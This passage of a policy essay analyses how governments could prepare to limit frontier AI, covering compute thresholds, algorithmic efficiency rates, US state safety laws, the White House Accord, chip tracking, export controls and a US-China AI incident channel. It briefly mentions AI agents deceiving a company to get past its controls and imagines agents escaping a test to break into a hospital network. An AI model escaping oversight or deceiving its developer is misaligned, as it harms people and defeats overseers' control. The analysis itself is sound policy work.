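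How much this matters depends on whether AI research can speed up without more chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that if software improvements feed on themselves, hardware limits would not stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, and safeguards that had been adequate could quickly fail. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a review of past advances that found the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and test. If that still holds, a model confined to a few chips could not do the most valuable research, and compute limits would slow AI researchers as well as human ones. The evidence so far doesn't show whether AI research can speed up much without more chips.

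It is also unclear how close the line is. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reviewed the evidence in August 2026 in response to the AI employees' petition. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic had estimated that AI research would be fully automated by 2028, and a simple forecast by the research organisation METR was that more than 99% of AI research tasks would be automated by 2032. In one open-ended safety project, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a similar time. But independent tests had not yet found any recent acceleration in overall AI capabilities.

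Barnett would let existing models keep running because they are not catastrophically dangerous. But IFP observes that each recent release has taken over more research work from people. At some point that becomes "substantial" help, but governments have no agreed test for when that point is reached.

### How fast a fixed limit goes out of date

Progress in algorithms also wears down limits without any such breakthrough. Take the sixteen H100s that Scher and colleagues would allow outside a monitored site. If training uses 40% of each chip's 10¹⁵ operations a second, then over the 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year the cluster performs

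16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP,

which is a fifth of the 10²⁴ limit. Now suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year. A year's run on the cluster will match what G times as much compute buys today after

t = log G / log r years.

Here G is 5. The cluster catches up after about 1.5 years of progress if r is 3, or about five months if r is 60. The training run then takes another year.

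The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which used models from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The sixtyfold rate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on a set of tests and measured how fast the minimum compute needed for each score fell. A subjectively weighted average of the results was sixtyfold a year, but the median was sixteenfold. The analyst forecast a twentyfold rate for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between twofold and 200-fold.

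Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains why the range is so wide. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and tests become too easy before they can be used to track a long trend. Some trend lines are therefore based on a handful of models, and one gave an absurd rate of 30,000-fold a year. Models can also do better on tests than in real use. The article's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

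The table applies these rates to the same sixteen chips. Its last column shows how long the chips would take to match a much larger training run, the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that xAI perhaps used for Grok 4. G is about 2,500 for that run.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Progress needed to match 10²⁴ FLOP today | Progress needed to match Grok 4's training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1.5 years | 7.1 years |
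| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 8 months | 3.4 years |
| 20-fold | MIRI, forecast | 6 months | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 5 months | 1.9 years |

The faster rates may not apply to a small cluster under an international agreement. Part of the measured progress comes from better data and from distillation, and if governments halted frontier training, developers would have no new stronger models to copy. Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones. In one experiment described by Epoch AI, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, close to what the sixteen chips perform in a year, the results imply progress of only 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the chips would need two years to match what a 10²⁴ FLOP training run achieves today. But this extrapolation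 covers five orders of magnitude and leaves out gains from better data and post-training.

Even at the slowest of these rates, a cut-off of sixteen chips would be out of date by about the time inspectors had found the clusters above it. Governments could keep lowering the cut-off, but at threefold a year it would fall from sixteen chips to one in two and a half years, and at sixtyfold a year in eight months. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Governments can therefore achieve more with less surveillance if they start early.

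### Which order the published plans choose

Scher and colleagues describe six stages leading from today's situation to their full agreement and beyond. They call this a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation, and they give no dates.

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries begin tracking chips and researching verification.
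2. Officials set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and give notice of large training runs.
3. The two governments negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Countries work on alignment and on the social and political problems that superintelligence would cause.
6. They build superintelligence safely.

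This order requires a little more political will at each stage, which makes it easy to begin. But governments might spend years on reports and declarations while a company trains the kind of model that makes the fourth stage unworkable. Some steps can also start before their stage. The opening declaration requires two leaders, but one government can track chips alone and test monitoring in its own data centres long before anyone negotiates a limit.

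*A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group ControlAI, puts national limits first. In Phase 0, "Safety", countries immediately adopt laws and institutions intended to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, "Stability", creates international institutions so that rivalry and rogue projects don't undo those controls. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", scientists work out how to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

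A similar earlier plan, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), set deadlines. It proposed that one major country cap training compute, ideally at 10²⁴ FLOP, then build a "kill switch" for emergencies and practise using it, for example by arranging with OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes. That country would also draft a treaty for most of the major AI powers to sign within twelve months of Britain's AI safety summit of November 2023, but no treaty followed.

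Starting with limits saves time if a government is willing, but that government then risks stopping alone. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, tries to address this by making the first limit conditional. The US government would ask companies to stop training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, press other countries to do the same, and say that it might lift the pause if they refused. Licensing would follow within about a year. The limit is a thousand times higher than MIRI's and about twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4, so it would not have affected the models of 2025.

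The AI Futures Project's plan starts with control of chips and leaves the pause until late. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and then move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can audit. Development would continue under a capability ceiling that the two countries raised together. The pause would come in the mid-2030s, when AI reached about the level of the most brilliant humans. The planners estimate that the search would find 98.5% of existing chips and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. If the share of hidden chips were several times larger, the project would need much less time.

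These plans disagree about when to limit AI, but they partly agree on what a limit requires. Miotti and Wasil say that a national cap would require monitoring advanced AI development, and that governments that cannot adopt a cap yet should at least build the institutions for one. American political will for binding limits was low in September 2026, and while it remains that low, a plan that starts with limits can get no further than building those institutions.

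### Acting now or waiting for evidence

Barnett argues for acting early because there may be no warning. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. Nobody knows what a model will be able to do until it is trained, and even then tests often miss important abilities. A government that waited for clear proof of danger might get it only after the dangerous model existed. Barnett therefore recommends steps that don't stop AI development: tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated, developing monitors, following companies' progress and talking to China.

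But ignorance of where the danger lies would have justified acting at almost any time, and early limits can be badly wrong. Miotti and Wasil's proposed cap would have banned training any model as large as GPT-4, which was already on the market, and all the larger models trained since. The world has so far survived those models, and the people who find them useful would have gone without them for a precaution that has not yet been needed. Supporters of the cap can reply that surviving those models does not show the risk was low. Still, this example suggests that a government should demand more evidence before limiting AI than before preparing to limit it.

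IFP takes roughly this position. It would have governments define in advance which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, and then steer companies' people and compute elsewhere only if research crosses those thresholds. Until then, it favours measures that

- target only serious and irreversible harms;
- don't slow the spread of existing AI;
- cost little, or bring other benefits, if the danger never appears;
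- don't penalise the more cautious companies and countries;
- don't create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

In Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, IFP's researchers are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm, but say their version of it will be impossible without preparation now. They argue that opponents of restriction also have a reason to prepare, because if AI causes a serious shock and no careful plan exists, frightened politicians may resort to a crude measure such as a ban on new data centres.

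The weak point of this approach is its trigger. If Barnett is right that nobody can reliably measure when a model becomes able to automate research, companies may cross the threshold before anyone notices. To avoid that, governments would have to set the threshold well below the level they fear, and would then sometimes slow AI development when there was no need to.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that governments will want to halt AI development within five years, and that preparation would raise their chance of succeeding from 20% to 50%. Preparing would then add three percentage points to the chance of a successful halt. That is worth an enormous amount to someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. Someone who thinks that danger is fantasy will see only the expense, although a list of where the chips are would also help to catch smugglers.

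Preparation can also backfire. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban may stockpile chips beforehand, which is a reason to start tracking chips before publicly discussing limits. Marsh is unsure whether export controls on chips make a deal with China more likely, by giving Beijing a reason to negotiate, or less likely, by making Washington keener to race. Several critics of the AI Futures Project's plan objected that tracking chips would create a "global panopticon", but Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects this. The objection is stronger against late action than early action, because searching for single chips intrudes on far more people than registering large data centres.

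The disagreement over limits is harder to resolve. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a model that can automate AI research, because controls would have to be much more invasive afterwards. *Introducing Plan A* warns of the opposite mistake, a halt that begins early and collapses before researchers have used the time. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends largely on how soon AI can do its own research. Governments now rely mostly on AI companies for that information. Automated AI research may be only a few years away, and it is the one event that Barnett rates as nearly irreversible. Requiring companies to report their progress towards it would not prevent it, but would at least give governments warning.

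## Domestic steps possible when will is low

A government can learn a lot about AI development on its own territory without limiting it or negotiating with anyone. Much of the early preparation Barnett recommends involves gathering information this way. By December 2026, American authorities had made much more progress on model reporting than on chip records. Three states, rather than the federal government, had set the binding reporting rules.

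### Reports on models and incidents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and had revenue above $500 million the year before. These companies must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control. With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk tests and of how much outsiders took part in them.

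The most useful report for later restriction is a private summary of any assessment of the risks from models the company uses internally. The company sends it to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. A company could use a model to automate AI research long before any customer saw it, so state officials may hear of such a model before the public does. But the company writes the summary and chooses the tests behind it, and the officials have no access to the model.

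Companies must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The definition is narrow, because the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model, the developer would not have to report it under SB 53 unless somebody got hurt. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI probably had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get past its controls. A government that might later want to restrict AI would need to know about losses of control and especially thefts, even when nobody is hurt.

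New York and Illinois have followed California closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will write detailed rules and, according to the law firm Davis Polk, share enforcement with the state's attorney general. The required plans and model reports are identical to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July, adds an outside audit.

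| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the main duties from January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline for most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
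| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

SB 53 does not require a company to announce a training run before starting it, or to disclose how many chips it has and where they are. California may share the reports it receives with the federal government but does not have to, even though only the federal government could negotiate with China.

The 10²⁶ threshold will also go out of date. If efficiency triples each year, then three years after the law's signing a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using only about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. California's legislators anticipated some of this. Their threshold counts the original training run plus reinforcement learning and other later training, and from January 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

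The European Union gets earlier warning because its AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ FLOP. Companies plan their compute in advance, so they usually know this before training ends. The Commission can therefore list large training runs, some still in progress, at a threshold ten times lower than California's. Companies must also test these models for serious risks, protect their weights and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. But the Act's duties apply only to models on the European market, so a developer could keep a model for internal research, or withhold it from Europe, without appearing on the list.

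China's registration system has a similar gap. Since August 2023, its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* have required companies whose public AI services could sway opinion to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The regulator is mainly concerned with the content these services give the public, including on politics, and the measures exempt companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. The registration rules alone would therefore not reveal unreleased models, though Beijing may well learn about them in other ways, since Chinese companies can hardly refuse to answer the government's questions.

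### Federal tests before release

The US government relies on voluntary cooperation from AI developers. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create compulsory licensing or approval.

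Earlier drafts had allowed 90 days, but officials worried about security compromised on 30 with colleagues who opposed regulation, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Officials finished the detailed framework by the August deadline, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies outside the briefings would have to decide whether to join a scheme they had not read, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted.

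Separate agreements cover testing by CAISI, the government's testing centre. OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since joined them, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

These reviews let federal officials examine a finished or nearly finished model themselves, which the state laws do not allow. Officials also gain practice in handling unreleased models securely. But companies can decline a review, and the order's tests cover only hacking. Barnett wants governments to watch most closely for progress in automating AI research, and a model could be excellent at that without crossing the NSA's threshold. The 30 days also come just before release, by which time the developer may have been using the model internally for months.

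OpenAI responded to the order by asking for more than the administration wanted, including compulsory testing by CAISI, independent audits and whistleblower protection. The Decoder attributes this to commercial interest as well as real concern. Large companies could afford compulsory tests more easily than small ones, and the tests might shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. Still, when a leading developer asks for binding rules, it is harder for opponents of those rules to claim that the industry could not operate under them.

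### Audits and whistleblowers

Both state reports and federal reviews depend heavily on what a company chooses to disclose. Illinois tries to correct this by requiring each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor, who must understand frontier model safety, checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law and explains each failure. The company then has 30 days to send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and to publish a redacted version.

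Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) correctly calls this a shift from self-reporting to independent verification, but the auditor mostly compares the company's conduct with the company's own plan. A developer with lax danger thresholds could follow them faithfully and pass. Illinois officials will therefore learn whether companies do what they promised, but much less about whether the promises were adequate. The fines are also small enough that companies will probably worry more about bad publicity. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue, and $3 million for later ones.

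A bigger problem is that audits don't begin until 2028, the year by which leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AI research to be fully automated. If they are right, AI may already be doing most of the research at the audited companies when the first reports come out.

Even so, audits could help later restriction by training future inspectors. An inspectorate would need staff who can read training records and test a company's safeguards, and Scher and colleagues assume that such staff exist before their agreement takes effect. Yearly audits would create this profession at the companies' expense. California has passed laws to set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Barnett suggests going further, with regular interviews of researchers and permanent on-site inspectors like those of the US Nuclear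 Regulatory Commission. But Beijing would not trust an auditor hired by an American company, so domestic audits can only prepare for international inspection.

An employee can reveal what a company left out of its reports and hid from its auditor. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing or silencing "covered employees" who tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a serious danger or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that speaking out contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the complaints with directors every quarter.

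However, covered employees are only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who prepares training runs or a technician who installs chips has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal acts, and neither training a very large model nor quietly buying chips is illegal. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would protect a much wider group, including contractors and suppliers. These people are more likely than a safety researcher to know about a hidden data centre.

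### The White House Accord, and whether promises replace laws

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (here meaning all AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
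- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that someone fixes the problems.

The companies accepted dates for some of this at a meeting with officials on 3 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for the controls in place and "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review its compliance. If the companies keep to these dates, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them.

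But the reports go to each company's own directors, and the government gains no right to see them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord also doesn't establish a common testing method or an auditor chosen by the government. A company that broke its promise would face embarrassment but no penalty. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

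Many supporters of regulation fear that such promises take the place of laws, and there is some evidence for this. President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from similar companies in July and September 2023, and three years later Congress was still considering a federal law with many of the same elements, the FRONTIER Act. The Accord leaves open whether the promises should become law "over time". The administration has strongly opposed state laws on AI developers and could cite the Accord to justify overriding them. SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law.

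SB 53 is evidence on the other side. The legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety plans voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public, so it made the practice compulsory. The voluntary plans had shown that the duty was workable and left companies with less to object to. OpenAI now supports the three similar state laws as the basis of a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

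Companies may also want a law to reduce their antitrust risk. The Accord's signers have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Crowell & Moring warn that this could raise antitrust concerns, because the law limits competitors' freedom to agree to restrain themselves. Plaintiffs have already sued over companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A statute that required the same standards would remove much of this risk.

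On this evidence, voluntary promises have helped when a legislature was ready to build on them. They have caused little delay otherwise, since Congress would probably not have acted in 2023 anyway. The Accord would do serious harm if Congress or the courts used it to override the state laws without replacing them. California already allows a fair exchange, in which its emergency office may let companies follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's if the federal one is at least as strict.

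### Records of chips and data centres

Laws about AI models don't cover the hardware that a training limit would depend on. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI did require anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power to the Commerce Department. The cut-off was 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, and in 2026 Barnett still listed compulsory hardware reporting among the steps governments should take.

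A president can therefore introduce such a requirement with a signature, but the next president can remove it just as easily. A statute would last longer. The cut-off would also need to be far lower to support a training limit as strict as the one in MIRI's draft.

Most AI chips are in American data centres, and the government can find the large centres even without a register. Smaller holdings are harder to find, so Barnett suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. Small users could still run their models, while the chips stayed in a few large buildings. Many universities and start-ups would object, because renting leaves them dependent on a handful of companies for both access and price. Given this drawback, a government with low will might prefer to require small buyers to register their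 chips.

A domestic register would list the owners, sites and numbers of chips, but not what the chips were doing. Officials might leave military data centres off it, and China could not tell from the register whether it was complete. Barnett thinks outside evidence such as satellite pictures could partly reassure a rival about secret sites, which is a reason to keep the records in a form another government could one day check.

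Registers also go out of date when owners move chips. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips for export to have a mechanism that verifies their location. In early December 2026, Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls as part of its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun. Barnett proposes requiring a location mechanism that cannot be switched off on all new AI chips, because inspectors would have little use for one that can stop reporting.

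### Export controls and China's willingness to cooperate

Export controls already produce some records of chip sales. A company that wants to export a controlled chip applies to the Commerce Department for a licence and names the buyer and destination. Officials then know about the legal sale but do not automatically learn about later resale or smuggling.

On 19 November 2026, a new rule extended licensing to advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). The Commerce Department will now learn more about the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, at least from data centres that apply for licences.

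The rule is in tension with Barnett's advice on cloud access. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia uses hardware in a known building, in a country the US government can pressure. If the Commerce Department refuses the licence, the company may turn to smuggled chips, or to Chinese chips in places American officials know less about. The rule probably slows Chinese developers, but it could make their hardware harder to count.

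Controls on the machines that make chips matter more for later restriction than controls on the chips, because inspectors would have to watch every new factory able to make AI chips. Barnett argues that governments should, at a minimum, allow chip-making equipment to be exported only to countries likely to accept verification later. The Netherlands, with American encouragement, already keeps ASML's most advanced machines out of China.

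Critics argue that export controls make China less willing to cooperate. Beijing can reasonably see the controls as an attempt to keep it behind, and may then see an American proposal to limit AI as a way to make its disadvantage permanent. The controls also give China a strong reason to build a complete chip industry of its own. If it succeeds, production will spread to factories that American officials cannot enter, which is what Barnett wants to prevent.

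Supporters reply that China wanted its own chip industry before the controls began, and that a shortage of chips gives Beijing something to gain from a deal. A smaller Chinese stock of chips would also be easier to count. Nobody seems to have good evidence from inside the Chinese government about which effect is larger.

The best design for US chip export controls depends partly on what the government wants them to achieve. If it hopes to slow down alone, it needs a lead, and restricting China's access to chips helps create one. If it hopes for a joint limit, it needs chips to be made in few factories and a good record of where they go. In that case, selling some chips to China for use at known sites might do little harm, and might even help. Those sales would reduce the American lead, however, so a government that has not decided between the two aims will find it hard to design the controls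 well. Whichever it chooses, it could tell China which controls it would relax in return for verified limits, because China otherwise has little reason to think that cooperation would change anything.

### How much of MIRI's list is done

In an appendix called "What can we do today?", Scher and colleagues listed steps governments could begin immediately, as a starting point for discussion. The list includes both domestic measures and ones that need foreign partners, such as hotlines to China. The table gives a rough judgement of US progress on the main domestic items a year later.

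| Item on the list | Progress by December 2026 | What exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A government team to assess AI models | Mostly done | CAISI and the NSA, though companies take part by choice |
| AI strategy led from the White House | Mostly done | The Super Intelligence Force |
| Private briefings for officials on the newest AI | In part | Quarterly summaries to California; voluntary federal access |
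| An agency to study AI's effects on weapons, hacking and automated research | In part | A federal process for hacking |
| Recruitment of experts | In part | Expanded federal hiring of cybersecurity specialists |
| Plans for responding to incidents | In part | A clearinghouse for software flaws |
| Protection of AI projects against theft | In part | State laws that make companies publish their security practices |
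| Rules for AI agents | In part | A promise in the Accord to stop models from hacking other systems |
| Up-to-date export controls | In part | Licensing of chips that serve Chinese companies remotely |
| Chip production in few countries | In part | Controls on chip-making machines, while China builds its own industry |
| A record of where AI chips are | Barely begun | Export licences and smuggling cases |

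Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. Its leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, so it brings together agencies that rarely work on the same problem, as Scher and colleagues wanted. But its stated purpose is to keep America ahead. The clearinghouse, which Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) described in July, brings together AI developers and essential services, such as hospitals and energy networks, to share the software flaws that AI systems find and to coordinate repairs. This should limit the damage from a hacking model, but would do little about a model that had escaped its developer's control.

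Worries about hackers and Chinese competition are enough to explain most of what the US federal government has done. They also explain why it has done less to count chips inside the United States, which does not catch foreign hackers, and to measure progress towards automated AI research, which matters mainly to people who fear where that research leads.

Some of the gaps would still be easy to close. The president could add automated AI research to the NSA's classified tests by amending the June order. California could make companies report every theft of a frontier model's weights, whether or not it led to an injury. A register of large clusters would meet more resistance, because companies guard their plans and some politicians would see it as the first step towards a limit. They would be partly right, but opponents of a limit might still accept a register as a way to catch smugglers.

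## Talks, incident channels and information exchange between governments

An American register of chips would be more useful to a later agreement if China also kept one and the two governments compared them. They are far from doing that, but several easier joint steps lead towards it. The table lists five, none of which limits what anyone may build. They are ordered from least to most political will required, which depends mainly on how much each government has to reveal.

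| Step | What each government gives up | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talks | Officials' time | One session in September; no second session announced |
| Incident channel | News of its own accidents | Agreed in September; no announcement that it is open |
| Shared testing practice | Some of its methods for finding dangerous abilities | A planned subject of the talks |
| Advance notice of large training runs | Its companies' plans | Proposal only |
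| Exchange of data-centre locations | A map of its computing power | Proposal only |

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Xi Jinping and President Biden authorised their governments' first official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. The talks, held in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. Four people who were there told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon changed the subject to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, says China naturally sees any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap".

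Sullivan also thinks Chinese officials really did find the extreme risks abstract, because they expected AI to matter mostly in factories and other specific uses. Daniel Remler, who took part in the talks for the State Department, doubts this. He points out that Chinese researchers follow American AI closely and have complained about their shortage of computing power. Evidence of danger could change China's position if Sullivan is right, but if Remler is right, China may have been bargaining and would want something in return for its cooperation.

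That November, at a meeting in Peru, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. They probably gave up little by agreeing, since neither seemed to want a machine to start a nuclear war, and neither can check that the other is keeping the promise. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it showed little interest until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026.

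Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, officials quietly discussed an emergency channel. After the visit, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two countries would set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh) recounts that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said discussions on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors would probably begin within four to eight weeks. The first session of the dialogue took place about eighteen weeks later. In the meantime, Chinese commentators argued that Washington wanted to talk only because it feared China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026).

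The session was part of trade consultations in New York and Washington on 20–23 September. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead both the consultations and the AI dialogue, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

The US and Chinese governments published short texts after Xi's state visit to Washington, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using "SI" to mean all AI, "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026". It also said the countries had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council used almost the same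 words, but wrote "AI" instead of "SI" and put the next exchange "in November". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House did not define an incident. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it is also unclear what the governments would tell each other about one.

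Officials soon described the dialogue's purpose differently. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called it an "important pathway" for global AI governance and wanted the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The two positions can coexist while the talks are about accidents, but they would conflict if either side proposed a rule.

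Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's written account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua reported nothing about military AI, a round of the dialogue or the incident channel.

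American officials made larger spoken claims the next day. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" but gave no details or dates, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

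Bessent's wording also varied. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and also that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first would cover a single drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to begin a campaign. Neither government has explained which it meant or how anyone would check compliance.

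It is doubtful whether the November round of the dialogue took place. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the Board of Trade, another body that came out of the year's summits, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. By early December, neither government had announced a round of the AI dialogue. Bessent was in Shenzhen, so he may have discussed AI with Chinese officials there, and the governments could later count that as the round. Neither had announced that the incident channel was open or named the people who would answer it, so the two countries seem so far to have only an agreement to build one.

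### How an incident channel would work

Suppose AI agents built by an American company escape during a test and break into a Chinese hospital's network. Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American servers and might conclude that the US government had ordered it. A quick warning could correct that mistake and help the hospital shut the agents out. But the company would first have to notice the escape and tell the US government. An official there would have to judge it serious enough to pass on, and would need to know whom to contact in Beijing and how much to reveal.

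The first weak point in an incident channel is the company's report to its own government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. In the United States, the binding rules are state laws. California allows 15 days to report most incidents and does not have to pass those reports to the federal government, so Washington might have nothing to share in the hours when a warning would help most. China requires rapid reporting of serious incidents, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, and its 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

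Elmgren and Koh consider the reporting systems of both the US and China underdeveloped. They would still start setting up the channel now, because this will take time and waiting for mature systems may take too long. This seems right, but using the channel with poor information is risky. If the US government didn't mention an incident because it didn't know about it, the Chinese government might think it was hiding the incident.

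The governments would also have to agree on a threshold for giving notice. Elmgren and Koh would have them report any sudden event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, likewise expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm. Triolo suggests a much lower threshold, with notice given whenever an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country.

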